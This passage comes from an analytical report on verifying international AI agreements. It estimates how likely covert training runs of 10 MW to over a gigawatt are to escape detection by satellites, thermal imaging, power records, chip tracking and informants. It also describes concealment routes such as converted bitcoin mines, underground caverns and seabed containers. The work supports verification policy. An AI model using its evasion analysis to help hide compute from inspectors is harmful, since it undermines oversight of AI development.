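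This growth makes a covert site less conspicuous, but mainly if the verifier can't rule out the ordinary sites. Under an agreement, most owners would declare their data centres, and commercial lists would help identify the rest. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) used one such list, from the data company Baxtel, with 2,144 US data centres. Although the list is paid and checked, it gave no power capacity for 349 of them, or about one in six.

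A verifier could probably identify the owner and stated purpose of nearly every facility that draws 100 MW or more, leaving only a few unexplained. That isn't practical at 0.1 MW, where ordinary shops and offices, as well as data centres, can look like a training site.

### What the numbers mean for false alarms

A covert site is much harder to find when many ordinary sites could be mistaken for it. Suppose, using invented rates, that a verifier's screening method flags 90% of covert sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and that one covert site is hidden among a number of ordinary candidates.

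With 20,000 ordinary candidates, about the middle of Pilz and Heim's range for data centres above 0.1 MW, the method produces about 200 false alarms. The probability that a flagged site is the covert one is

0.9 / (0.9 + 200) = 0.4%

With 50 ordinary candidates, the expected number of false alarms is 0.5, and the probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

| Ordinary candidates | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged site is the covert one |
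|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 64% |

The method is equally accurate in all three cases. A government would have trouble justifying an accusation, or even a demand for an inspection, on a 0.4% chance, but a 64% chance is a reasonable basis for requesting an inspection.

The example also assumes that small sites produce as strong a signal as large ones, which makes them look easier to find than they are. In practice a method will miss more small sites and raise more false alarms, so the gap between small and large sites is wider than in the table.

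Screening misses the covert site one time in ten, however few candidates there are. But with only 50 candidates, the verifier can inspect them all instead of relying on screening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes satellite and aerial images as especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. Images shorten the list, and inspectors find out what is in the buildings. A government may be able to carry out 200 inspections on its own territory to find one covert site, but negotiating that many with a rival state would be much harder, particularly if some of the buildings were military.

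Checking power records as well as images can shorten the list further. If the records had the same error rates as the images and their errors were unrelated, only two of the 200 false alarms would remain, and the chance that a site flagged by both methods was the covert one would rise from 0.4% to about 29%. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend this combination and describe the two methods as independent. That is probably too optimistic about false alarms, because a cryptocurrency mine has both large cooling equipment and a steady power draw, so both methods would tend to flag it. The combination should work better against buildings that have only one of these features, such as a big shopping centre that has cooling towers but shuts at night.

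### What thermal satellites add

Ordinary satellite cameras record sunlight reflected from a building, so they show the cooling equipment but not whether it is running. Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, published one of a roughly 700 MW bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 metres across. The chillers, transformers and electrical yards in use appear warmer than the idle ones, so an analyst can see which parts of the site are active. SatVu was advertising its own product, but the physics behind the claim is simple.

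Thermal imaging could find some data centres that the cooling method misses, because a building with no visible fans still has to release its heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres may also stand out by staying within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and the cooling run constantly. A verifier would need several images taken at different hours to see this, and cold stores and other industries that run around the clock might show similar patterns.

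Resolution limits how small a site thermal imaging could identify. At 3.5 metres per pixel, a 10 MW building of 2,000 square metres covers about 160 pixels, enough to separate the cooling equipment from the rest of the roof. A 12-metre container covers two or three pixels. The free thermal images from the US Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, so one pixel covers five times the area of the 10 MW building. SatVu launched a second satellite with 3.5-metre resolution, HotSat-2, in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful details of data centres to be visible at that resolution, but lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research. Rockdale is so large that it is a poor test of the lower limit.

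Cooling towers may also stand out less in thermal images than one would expect from the amount of heat they remove. Much of that heat leaves as water vapour, so the equipment's surfaces stay closer to the temperature of the surrounding air.

Thermal images can't show what a site is computing, because Bitcoin mining, inference and training all turn electricity into heat and would need the same cooling at the same power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could even distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

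## Can a run of about ten megawatts be hidden?

Someone could probably hide a 10 MW site for as long as one training run takes, though the odds depend heavily on whether the local government is searching for the site or protecting it. Roughly the same is true of sites from about 5 to 30 MW. A 5 MW site holds about 3,850 H100s and can run on one street feeder. A 30 MW site holds about 23,000 H100s and draws 39 MW at its connection. It usually needs its own substation but is still below the 50 MW threshold of the US grid registers.

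### Where such a load looks ordinary

Many factories already have a connection of 10 MW or more, so a site in an industrial building may not need a new power line. The utility would still see a load that is steadier than most factories' loads. From above, the cooling equipment would look too large for the building. Neighbours might notice that the factory takes in no raw materials and ships no products.

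In rented data-centre space, heavy cooling and a steady load are normal, so a training run would not stand out in satellite images or power records. But the landlord signs the contract for the power and lets the equipment in, and AI servers need far more power per cabinet than ordinary ones. A ten-megawatt tenant is also a large one, since most data centres draw less than that in total. The landlord may not know what the chips are computing, but can tell an inspector who rents the space and roughly what is in it.

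A large university, hospital complex or military base can draw tens of megawatts, often with one bill for dozens of buildings. An extra 10 MW would still raise that bill noticeably, and new cooling equipment would appear beside one of the buildings. Many people at a university might ask what the equipment is for, but a military base has fewer such people and can keep outsiders away.

A verifier can place sensors near a suspected building to pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even if the machines are underground. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as a way to confirm a suspicion, because the sensors have to be close to the site.

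An observer can also notice a load and misjudge its purpose. *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm* (Meyer, 2021) describes a police raid on an industrial unit in the West Midlands of England. A drone had detected a lot of heat there, and officers had noted ventilation ducts and visitors at odd hours. They expected a cannabis farm but found a Bitcoin mine running on stolen electricity.

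### Hidden Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and earn coins for correct ones. The machines run day and night and turn their electricity into heat, as AI chips do. Some governments have banned mining, and others prosecute miners who steal power, so there is a good deal of evidence about people hiding this kind of load.

China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. At the time, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, was estimating each country's share of world mining from the internet addresses that miners used to connect to mining pools, which are groups that share the work and the rewards. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that China's estimated share fell to zero in July and August, jumped to 22.29% in September, and was still 21.11% in January 2022. The centre doubted that miners could have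 found or built so much hidden capacity in a month. It thought that many had probably kept running and disguised their location by connecting through other countries. If so, a leading public measure failed to detect a large part of China's mining industry for two months while it was still running.

China's share of Bitcoin mining was 14% at the end of October 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives the newest estimate, 12.2%, or about 115 billion billion guesses per second. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, a rough figure for current machines, that takes 2.3 GW, equal to the power draw of 230 sites of 10 MW each.

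Neither estimate includes a count of sites. The Cambridge centre describes the hidden mines as small and scattered, and says some use electricity from outside the public grid. It is also unclear how hard local officials have looked for them, although Philpot attributes some of the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. The Chinese figures suggest that gigawatts of banned computing can keep running for years, but they don't show that any single 10 MW site survived a serious search.

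Malaysia has better figures on individual sites. Its energy ministry told parliament that miners illegally used electricity at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, and that this cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion (Eng, *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*).

Most of these mines were tiny compared with a training site. The authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid. A modern machine draws about 3.3 kW, so a typical mine drew around 80 kW, less than a hundredth of what a 10 MW site draws.

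Some mines lasted much longer than others. One group in Johor had run 71 machines in four rented premises for about a month before police raided them in July 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). The national figures imply a longer average. The loss per site was about 330,000 ringgit, which would buy 660,000 kilowatt-hours at a typical business price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour. A mine drawing 80 kW would use that much in about eleven months. This estimate is rough because the losses and the seizures cover different periods and slightly different sites.

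The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes several methods the searchers used. They flew drones to look for unexpected heat, and police on the ground carried handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents complained about strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings miners played to cover the sound of their machines. The utility also keeps a database of suspect premises and their owners or tenants. In general, a utility can find theft by comparing the electricity it sends down a feeder with the total on the customers' meters.

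That comparison wouldn't reveal a training site that paid for its electricity, and its operator would have little reason to steal it. At $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 100-day run at 10 MW of IT power costs about $2.5 million, while the chips cost about $240 million.

A larger Malaysian mine operated in a mostly empty shopping mall from early 2022 until early 2025, and left after a TikTok video of it went viral. Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator pays for power and taxes, and The Star doesn't accuse this one of theft. The mine may have lasted three years simply because nobody had grounds to close it.

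In a case closer to ten megawatts, Tehran's police chief announced in June 2021 that officers had seized 7,000 cryptocurrency mining machines from an abandoned factory. Depending on the model, these would have drawn roughly 10 to 20 MW. Someone had illegally assembled a load of that size in a capital city before the police found it.

Iran's total mining rate is weak evidence of how well illegal mines stay hidden, because it also includes state-linked mining. Philpot estimates that the rate fell from about 9 to 2 billion billion guesses per second after US and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged the power supply.

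### How training differs from mining

Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently and need only a modest internet connection. An operator can divide 10 MW of them among a hundred buildings, and if the police raid one, the others keep running. The chips in a training run, however, constantly exchange results over very fast links, so they are normally kept at one site. Splitting the run across distant sites is possible but creates other problems.

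Mining equipment is also cheap. About 3,000 machines, at a few thousand dollars each, would draw 10 MW and cost around $10 million, compared with $240 million for the H100s. A miner can afford to lose some machines and can move the rest in a van. Moving a training site means taking apart nearly a thousand eight-chip servers and their network, then finding another building with enough power and cooling.

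These differences make a training site easier to catch than a mine of the same size. But a miner has to stay hidden for as long as the machines are earning money, whereas a training run may need only 100 days, plus some months to install and test the equipment. If the eleven-month estimate is about right, an average illegal mine in Malaysia lasted long enough for both, even though it was stealing power.

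### What else could give the site away

Chip purchases leave records with manufacturers, shippers, customs offices and banks. In *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026) used similar records, of mining hardware exports from the main producing economies, to estimate where crypto mining takes place. Their estimates correlated strongly with the Cambridge centre's, and they argue that shipments are harder to disguise than internet addresses.

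The method has gaps that would also matter for AI chips. It can't measure mining in the economies that make the equipment, and it generally misses equipment that buyers re-export to a third country. It also identifies only the country, so a verifier would still have to find the site.

Public records of AI chips are currently far too incomplete for anyone to notice that the 7,700 needed for a 10 MW site are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for. The 7,700 chips would be less than 1% of that million and 0.04% of all the chips.

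A register that tracked each chip by serial number would work much better than comparing totals, because an inspector could ask an owner to produce a particular batch. It would work best for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, a verifier would only have to search for chips already in circulation when the agreement began. Someone who had set aside 7,700 chips before then could still use them.

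The site also needs servers, network switches, cooling equipment and replacements for parts that fail. Each supplier knows where it delivered its goods. Many of these orders would look normal for a factory or an ordinary data centre, but hundreds of AI servers and the network that connects them would be harder to explain.

Training also takes more people than mining cryptocurrency. A manager and two technicians ran all four premises in the Johor case, according to *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (The Straits Times, 2026). A 10 MW training site would need electrical and cooling technicians, network engineers and people who know how to train a large model. Fifty people in all is a reasonable guess, though some of the technicians might not know what the site was for.

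The researchers may be the easiest of these people to watch. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier AI development. Intelligence agencies could look for signs of secret hiring, or for several specialists leaving their jobs at about the same time. Watching researchers will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, which Scher expects to happen within several years. A covert project would then need fewer people and so have fewer potential informants.

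Anyone involved in the run could report the site. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple to set up but of unclear effectiveness, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

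A simple calculation shows how much the number of people and the time matter. Suppose that fifty people know about the site and that each has the same independent chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − yearly chance per person)^(people × years)

The yearly chances below are invented.

| Yearly chance per person | Exposed within one year | Exposed within three years |
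|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 40% | 78% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99% |

One year is enough to install the equipment and finish a run, and three years would allow several. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a threat or a reward affects everyone at once. Nobody knows the true rate for a secret AI project, and it would differ greatly between a company whose staff can call a hotline and a military programme whose staff face prison for talking.

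### A private firm or a state

A private firm in a country that enforces the agreement has to hide the run from its own government. Officials can order the utility to list every customer with a large, steady load, compare the list with known factories and data centres, and inspect the rest. At 10 MW the list would be fairly short. Officials can also demand records from landlords, banks and customs, and get a search warrant. The firm's best hope is that nobody draws up the list, or that an official accepts a plausible explanation without entering the building.

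A state that hides its own project controls most of those records. It can withhold electricity data, refuse access to its airspace and station guards at the site. Foreign verifiers would be left with satellite images, intelligence work, defectors and the sales records of countries that make chips. An agreement could also give them a right to inspect. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, with no right of refusal, although no member has ever made such a demand.

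A government may also enforce a ban on everyone except itself. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that mining there grew by 20% in the following quarter's figures. The state runs most of the country's mines, and the crackdown targets private miners who draw on the residential grid. Raids on private AI developers would likewise be poor evidence that a government had no covert site of its own.

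### How likely is the run to go unnoticed?

Any estimate is a judgment, because the mining cases are an imperfect comparison and nobody can count the sites that were never found. A state that already has the chips and hides a single 10 MW site has perhaps an 80% chance of finishing one run before foreign verifiers identify the site. The site might stay hidden for several years, but that is much less certain, because informants would have more time to come forward and intelligence agencies more time to search.

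A private firm in a country that enforces the rule has perhaps an even chance of completing a run if officials rely on tips and routine records. Its chance would be much lower if officials kept a chip register and checked every unexplained load of a few megawatts or more. They would then probably find the site within months, possibly before training began.

Finding the site after the run has finished is of limited use. Officials could seize the chips and prevent another run, but the trained model is a set of files that fits on a few storage drives, and its owner may already have copied it elsewhere.

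## Can a run of hundreds of megawatts be hidden?

Verification researchers differ on whether a run this large can be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they say a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW and can perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, about the size of the Grok 4 run. Scher and colleagues put more weight on how easily satellites can see the equipment that brings in the power.

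The two views conflict less than they seem to. Power lines make a covert site's existence hard to hide, but they reveal little about its purpose, so outsiders may mistake it for, say, a smelter.

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss deliberate concealment only briefly and say they have not investigated it enough. The only numerical limit they give is the roughly one million AI chips that may have no traceable owner. A hidden cluster could hardly be larger than that, but one of 100,000 chips would need only a tenth of them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. A shortage of untracked chips would therefore not necessarily prevent a covert site of this size.

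The power that 100,000 H100-equivalents need is also falling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates that one operating site has 51,000 H100-equivalents on 42 MW, which implies 82 MW for 100,000. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that a site under construction near Narvik will have 265,000 on 92 MW by the end of 2026, or 35 MW for 100,000. With the newest chips, the cluster in dispute would need only a little more power than the sites of 5 to 30 MW that someone could probably hide for one run. But a current frontier run still draws 150 to 200 MW, and a site of that size is much more conspicuous.

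### Taking over an existing connection

A new grid connection for hundreds of megawatts usually takes two to five years, but aluminium smelters and large bitcoin mines already have one. A smelter that makes 160,000 tonnes a year draws about 260 MW, the same as a 200 MW training site once cooling and other overheads are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government data on single bitcoin mines of up to 500 MW.

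Companies already openly convert sites with large grid connections to new uses. The Rockdale bitcoin mine in Texas stands on the grounds of a closed Alcoa smelter and took over its grid connection. Elsewhere in Texas, Galaxy Digital is turning its Helios bitcoin mine into a data centre campus for the cloud company CoreWeave. The three planned phases total 526 MW of IT power, according to Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026). A covert conversion of this kind might need no new power lines.

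A run of hundreds of megawatts would probably need new buildings or new cooling equipment. Galaxy's latest building at Helios has about 32,500 square metres of floor and is due in June 2028, some nineteen months after the company registered it. Bitcoin machines can run in simple sheds with fans that blow outdoor air through them, but cabinets of AI chips that draw over 100 kW each need liquid cooling. Wilson Center's *Kolos Data Center* describes a planned 1,000 MW data centre at Ballangen, Norway, whose buyer switched in 2018 to cryptocurrency mining, which needs simpler facilities. A mine converted to training would have to add cooling equipment outdoors. Cooling 200 MW would take about fourteen fans as large as those at Google's Omaha building.

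An existing building can be converted quickly. By xAI's account, it turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into Colossus 1 in 122 days. The factory's power connection was far too small, so the company had to bring in gas turbines. An analyst who checked a covert site once a year could miss such a conversion while it was under way, but would see the finished cooling equipment in the next image.

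A bitcoin mine is a better disguise for a training run than a smelter because it has no raw materials or products to check. Its load is also as steady as a training site's. A smelter that makes 160,000 tonnes of aluminium a year needs more than 300,000 tonnes of alumina, the refined ore, or about six shiploads of 50,000 tonnes. If the alumina stops arriving but the site keeps drawing power, something else is using the electricity. A working smelter also loses roughly half its energy as heat, much of it through the roofs of its long halls. If it were converted to AI training, a thermal camera would show cooler roofs and hot new equipment beside them.

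An inspection would expose either disguise. Scher and colleagues point out that the inside of a data centre is unmistakable, and they suggest inspecting every smelter. That is manageable, since the world has roughly 200 aluminium smelters and the inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic. Hiding the purpose of a large site therefore works only if its host can refuse or delay visits.

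### Building underground

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine on the Norwegian coast. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025) describes halls 700 metres inside a mountain, with little visible from outside, and quotes the company's commercial chief as saying "we're hidden". The article puts the capacity in use at 80 MW. 3i Infrastructure, which has agreed to buy a majority stake, gives a lower and probably more reliable figure of 37 MW in operation, with another 43 MW under construction.

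Once that work is finished, the mine could hold about 97,000 H100-equivalents, if its chips were as efficient as those at CoreWeave's Norwegian site. So a commercial underground site will soon have room for a cluster almost exactly the size of the one in dispute. Lefdal is unusually large, though. Intacture, a data centre in a working dolomite mine in the Italian Alps, has a planned capacity of 5 MW (Chapman, 2024, *A Look at the World's First Data Center in an Active Mine*).

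Using an old mine may even save money. Lefdal's operator told Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* that it spends 40–50% of what a comparable building above ground would cost. Digging a new cavern would be slower and more visible. Matching Lefdal's 120,000 square metres of floor and 12-metre ceilings would mean removing over 1.4 million cubic metres of rock, and a heap that size is conspicuous unless it lies beside a working mine.

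Lefdal has also moved much of its electrical equipment out of sight. According to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*, when it raised its supply from 20 to 80 MW, it put the transformers in separate halls inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones. But the power still comes from the regional 132 kV network, so a verifier could follow a line from that network to the mountain and ask what was using the electricity.

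A hidden data centre would also have to get rid of its heat. Lefdal needs no cooling towers because it pumps in fjord water at about 8 °C and passes it through twelve heat exchangers, each able to remove 7.5 MW. Removing 80 MW would take about two cubic metres of water per second if the water warmed by 10 °C. The pipes can run under water, so a satellite analyst would not see the fans and chillers that normally reveal a data centre.

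A site far from water would be much easier to find, because the surrounding rock can't absorb the heat. In a hundred days, heat spreads only about three metres into solid rock. If the tunnel walls were kept 20 °C above the rock's original temperature, each square metre would absorb roughly 160 million joules in that time. An 80 MW load would produce about 7 × 10^14 joules, so it would need more than four square kilometres of wall, several times the likely wall area of a mine like Lefdal. An inland site would have to send its heat into a river or lake, or up to cooling equipment on the surface, so a verifier has fewer mountains to consider.

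The Soviet Union solved the same problem on a much larger scale at Krasnoyarsk-26, a closed city in Siberia. According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, its three plutonium-producing reactors and a chemical plant lay 250 to 300 metres underground, and two of the reactors discharged their cooling water directly into the Yenisei river until 1992. Reactors of this kind each gave off on the order of 2,000 MW of heat. The last three plutonium reactors in Siberia, one of them at Krasnoyarsk-26, also provided winter heating for about a quarter of a million people, according to *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium*.

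The city was so secret that until the end of the Cold War it had no public name, only a postbox number in Krasnoyarsk. Foreign governments learned of it anyway, partly from people who had been there. The National Security Archive has published a CIA report based on a source who worked at the construction site. Outsiders still got some details of what was there wrong. A 1991 document in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists correctly lists three reactors but describes them as probably heavy-water reactors. A 1992 document in the same archive lists them as graphite reactors.

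That mistake made little difference for plutonium, because foreign analysts already knew what the site was for. A similar mistake about an underground data centre could matter much more, because forbidden training and permitted inference look the same from outside.

### Building under water

An underwater data centre consists of sealed containers of servers on the seabed, connected to shore by a cable for power and data. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents this way.

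Existing underwater data centers draw far less than hundreds of megawatts. Microsoft's Project Natick ran one container of 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts and had no AI chips. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial sites. Its newest, off Shanghai, was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and is only partly under water.

Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW, including servers and networking, and allow up to 200 MW for newer hardware. The 200 MW figure fits 100,000 newer chips better than 100,000 H100-equivalents, since newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. At 2 MW per container, the cluster would need 75 to 100 containers spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

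Supplying that much power would be fairly easy, because existing submarine cables carry a gigawatt or more. Being under water also helps with cooling, which took only 3% of the facility's power in Natick's first trial. The network is harder to build. The usual cables between racks and their nearest switches reach about 50 metres at most, so the equipment has to sit close together in a precise arrangement. Teague and colleagues think a determined state could solve this problem.

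Repair is the main obstacle to hiding a large training run underwater. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and over 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can reseat a connector, clean an optical fibre or replace a switch, but with current underwater designs they have to bring up the whole container first.

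Natick's servers failed at about an eighth of the usual rate on land. Microsoft credits the dry nitrogen inside the container and the absence of people who might knock a cable loose. But nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in optical links, which Teague and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious reliability problem in large AI clusters.

The operator could install spare chips and work around the failures. Meta attributed about 78% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If each of these had permanently disabled an eight-chip server, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 30,000 in a hundred days. This estimate overstates server losses, because a restart clears many faults, but it ignores failed switches, each of which can cut off several servers. Thirty thousand spare H100s would cost about $900 million, on top of $3.1 billion for the cluster.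 This supports Teague and colleagues' view that only a rich state could manage such a run, and that it would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed.

Once the site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat. Sea-surface temperature naturally varies by around 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming from a 200 MW site below that range, and coastal currents are usually faster. In the still water of a lake, however, they estimate that the site would warm the water by about 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer when the warm surface layer doesn't mix with the water below. Thermal images might show that warming.

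Sound is only slightly more useful. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local grid, and an underwater microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. That would usually put the microphone inside the host country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so a verifier who heard the hum would still have to find its source. Small underwater vehicles could identify the source by mapping the seabed with sonar, but the host might detect them, so Teague and colleagues think an agreement should explicitly permit such surveys.

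The construction work would be easier to detect. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables this site would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find ships that switch off their transponders. The steel pressure hulls are another possible clue. Teague and colleagues assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards could make them, and satellites can watch those yards.

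Cable ships are probably a more dependable sign than shipyards. Some underwater designs fill the container with fluid at the same pressure as the sea, so it needs much less strength than a pressure hull. Teague and colleagues' reviewers doubted that anyone would use sealed, gas-filled hulls for a frontier run, which makes shipyards less useful to watch. Every design with power from shore needs a cable, but a state could have laid it before the agreement began or disguised the work as an ordinary commercial project. Repeated visits by repair vessels might then be the best remaining sign.

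Teague and colleagues conclude that a hidden site is more likely to be on land than underwater. An underground site is far easier to maintain than an underwater one, and an ordinary industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff attract little attention. They accept that either might be easier to detect than an underwater site once running. Their comparison is a judgment, and they studied the land-based sites in less detail, but it is persuasive because Lefdal shows that an underground site can reach tens of megawatts, while no underwater site has come close.

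### Controlling the power supply

A state can make any of these sites harder to identify by withholding its grid data. A foreign verifier would then have no meter readings with which to check whether a supposed smelter's load had changed. The state could also connect the site without public applications or hearings, so many of the documents that outside researchers use to find data centres would not exist.

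National electricity statistics wouldn't reveal a site this large in a big country. One with 260 MW of facility power uses about 2.3 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.02% of China's consumption. In Norway it would be nearly 2%, enough for a careful analyst to notice. A state could publish false figures for the site, but they would have to match evidence it doesn't control, such as the ore arriving at a smelter. If it refused to share grid data after promising to, other countries would have a reason to look more closely.

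Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state might power a run with naval reactors, which wouldn't need a grid connection. They estimate that each US naval reactor produces tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and count at least 100 of them. They think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a run split among many small sites, though it would take real effort. Their argument is about total supply, and doesn't show that a single site drawing that much power would stay hidden.

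Existing ships would also be awkward power stations, because most use much of their reactor's steam to turn the propellers directly and can't send their full output ashore without major changes. The closest working example is Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating power station with two reactors of a type developed for icebreakers. It supplies up to 70 MW of electricity to the Arctic port of Pevek from about 300 MW of reactor heat. A training site with 100 MW of IT power would need two such vessels, each about 140 metres long, and they would give off several times as much heat as the data centre.

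Only six countries operate nuclear-powered naval vessels, but they include the United States and China. Navies track one another's nuclear submarines closely and might notice if one stopped going to sea. If the covert site were at a naval base, the host could also refuse inspections on military grounds. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments avoid putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

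### How good are the odds?

A site of this size needs many more people than a ten-megawatt site. If a thousand builders, suppliers and staff knew enough to expose it, and each had a 0.2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of exposure within two years would be 98%. At a tenth of that rate, it would be 33%. These rates are invented, and most builders might believe they were working on an ordinary data centre. But even a strict state would have trouble keeping so many people quiet.

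A state that already has the chips and can refuse inspections has perhaps a 40% chance of finishing a 200 MW run before other countries are confident enough of the site's purpose to act. They would probably have noticed the site by then. If they could inspect any suspicious site at short notice, the chance might fall to 10%, mostly because they might fail to find an underground site. These figures are less certain than those for ten megawatts, because there are many known cases of small hidden bitcoin mines but none of a covert AI site this large.

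A private firm's chance of hiding a site of this size from its own government would be at most a few per cent, because its utility would know about the load. The firm's only realistic option would be to hide the run at a declared site.

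## Can a run of a gigawatt or more be hidden?

A site with a gigawatt of IT power draws about 1.3 GW at its connection, which is more than the city of Seattle uses on average. It is close to impossible to hide the existence of such a site, because construction takes a year or more and covers several square kilometres. It is much easier to hide what the chips are doing once the site is running.

### What outsiders saw at Abilene

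OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good test because outsiders have followed it from the start. It has 824 MW of IT power, or a little over a gigawatt for the whole facility. The site covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometres), and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. It would fill about 35,000 pixels in the free ten-metre satellite images, compared with a thousand for the 100 MW site at Ajman.

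Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the cost at $31.2 billion and gives a timeline of the construction, based on images, filings and company statements.

| Date | What outsiders could see or read | Estimated IT power in use |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Crews start clearing land for the first two buildings | None |
| June 2025 | Chillers stand beside building 1 | None |
| September 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars parked in neat rows, while trucks still surround building 2. Five gas turbines are in place and five more are under construction | 103 MW |
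| January 2026 | Building 2 looks finished, which fits the December completion date in a state filing. A 1 GW substation is nearly complete | 206 MW |
| March 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete but have fewer cars outside. The gas plant looks complete | 206 MW |
| September 2026 | Oracle, which owns the chips, tells investors that it has delivered six of the eight buildings | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | Epoch estimates that the last two buildings are running, based on how long earlier ones took | 824 MW |

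The land clearing was visible almost 16 months before the first building went into use, and the whole site took 29 months, which is typical. Among the large sites Epoch AI had tracked by November 2025, construction took 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of facility power, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection. A verifier who photographed every plausible area once a year would therefore usually catch a site of this size before it was finished.

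Abilene's owners were not trying to hide it, and public documents, including blueprints in an air permit application, made Epoch's work easier. A secretive state would not publish such documents, but it could not keep the cleared land, chillers, turbines and substation out of satellite images. Epoch's page for Abilene lists only five high-resolution images, so tracking a known site takes few images.

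Analysts without the documents would struggle to identify the owner or tell exactly when each building began operating. For example, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but Oracle's statement a month later implied that only the first two buildings were running. An error of a month or two matters little for determining whether the site exists.

Outsiders can also estimate a site's future computing capacity years in advance. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected that a site still under construction would have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, five times as many as Abilene.

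The number of people involved also makes the site harder to hide. Suppose that each of 3,000 workers had a 0.02% chance per year of exposing it, the lower of the invented rates used for a 200 MW site. The chance of exposure within two years would be 70%. Residents may also object to the noise or the demand on the local grid. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where another Stargate site is planned, has banned future data centres.

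### Gigawatts and national supply

In a medium-sized country, a gigawatt site would be visible even in the national electricity figures. Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and it gives 30 GW as a percentage of several countries' supply. It calculated these percentages from the electricity each country generated in 2024, so they are shares of average output, not of generating capacity as Epoch describes them. Average output is well below capacity, which is what the power stations could produce if they all ran at once. The last column scales Epoch's figures down to a single site.

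| Country | 30 GW as a share of average output | One 1.3 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| United States | 5% | 0.2% |
| Japan | 25% | 1.1% |
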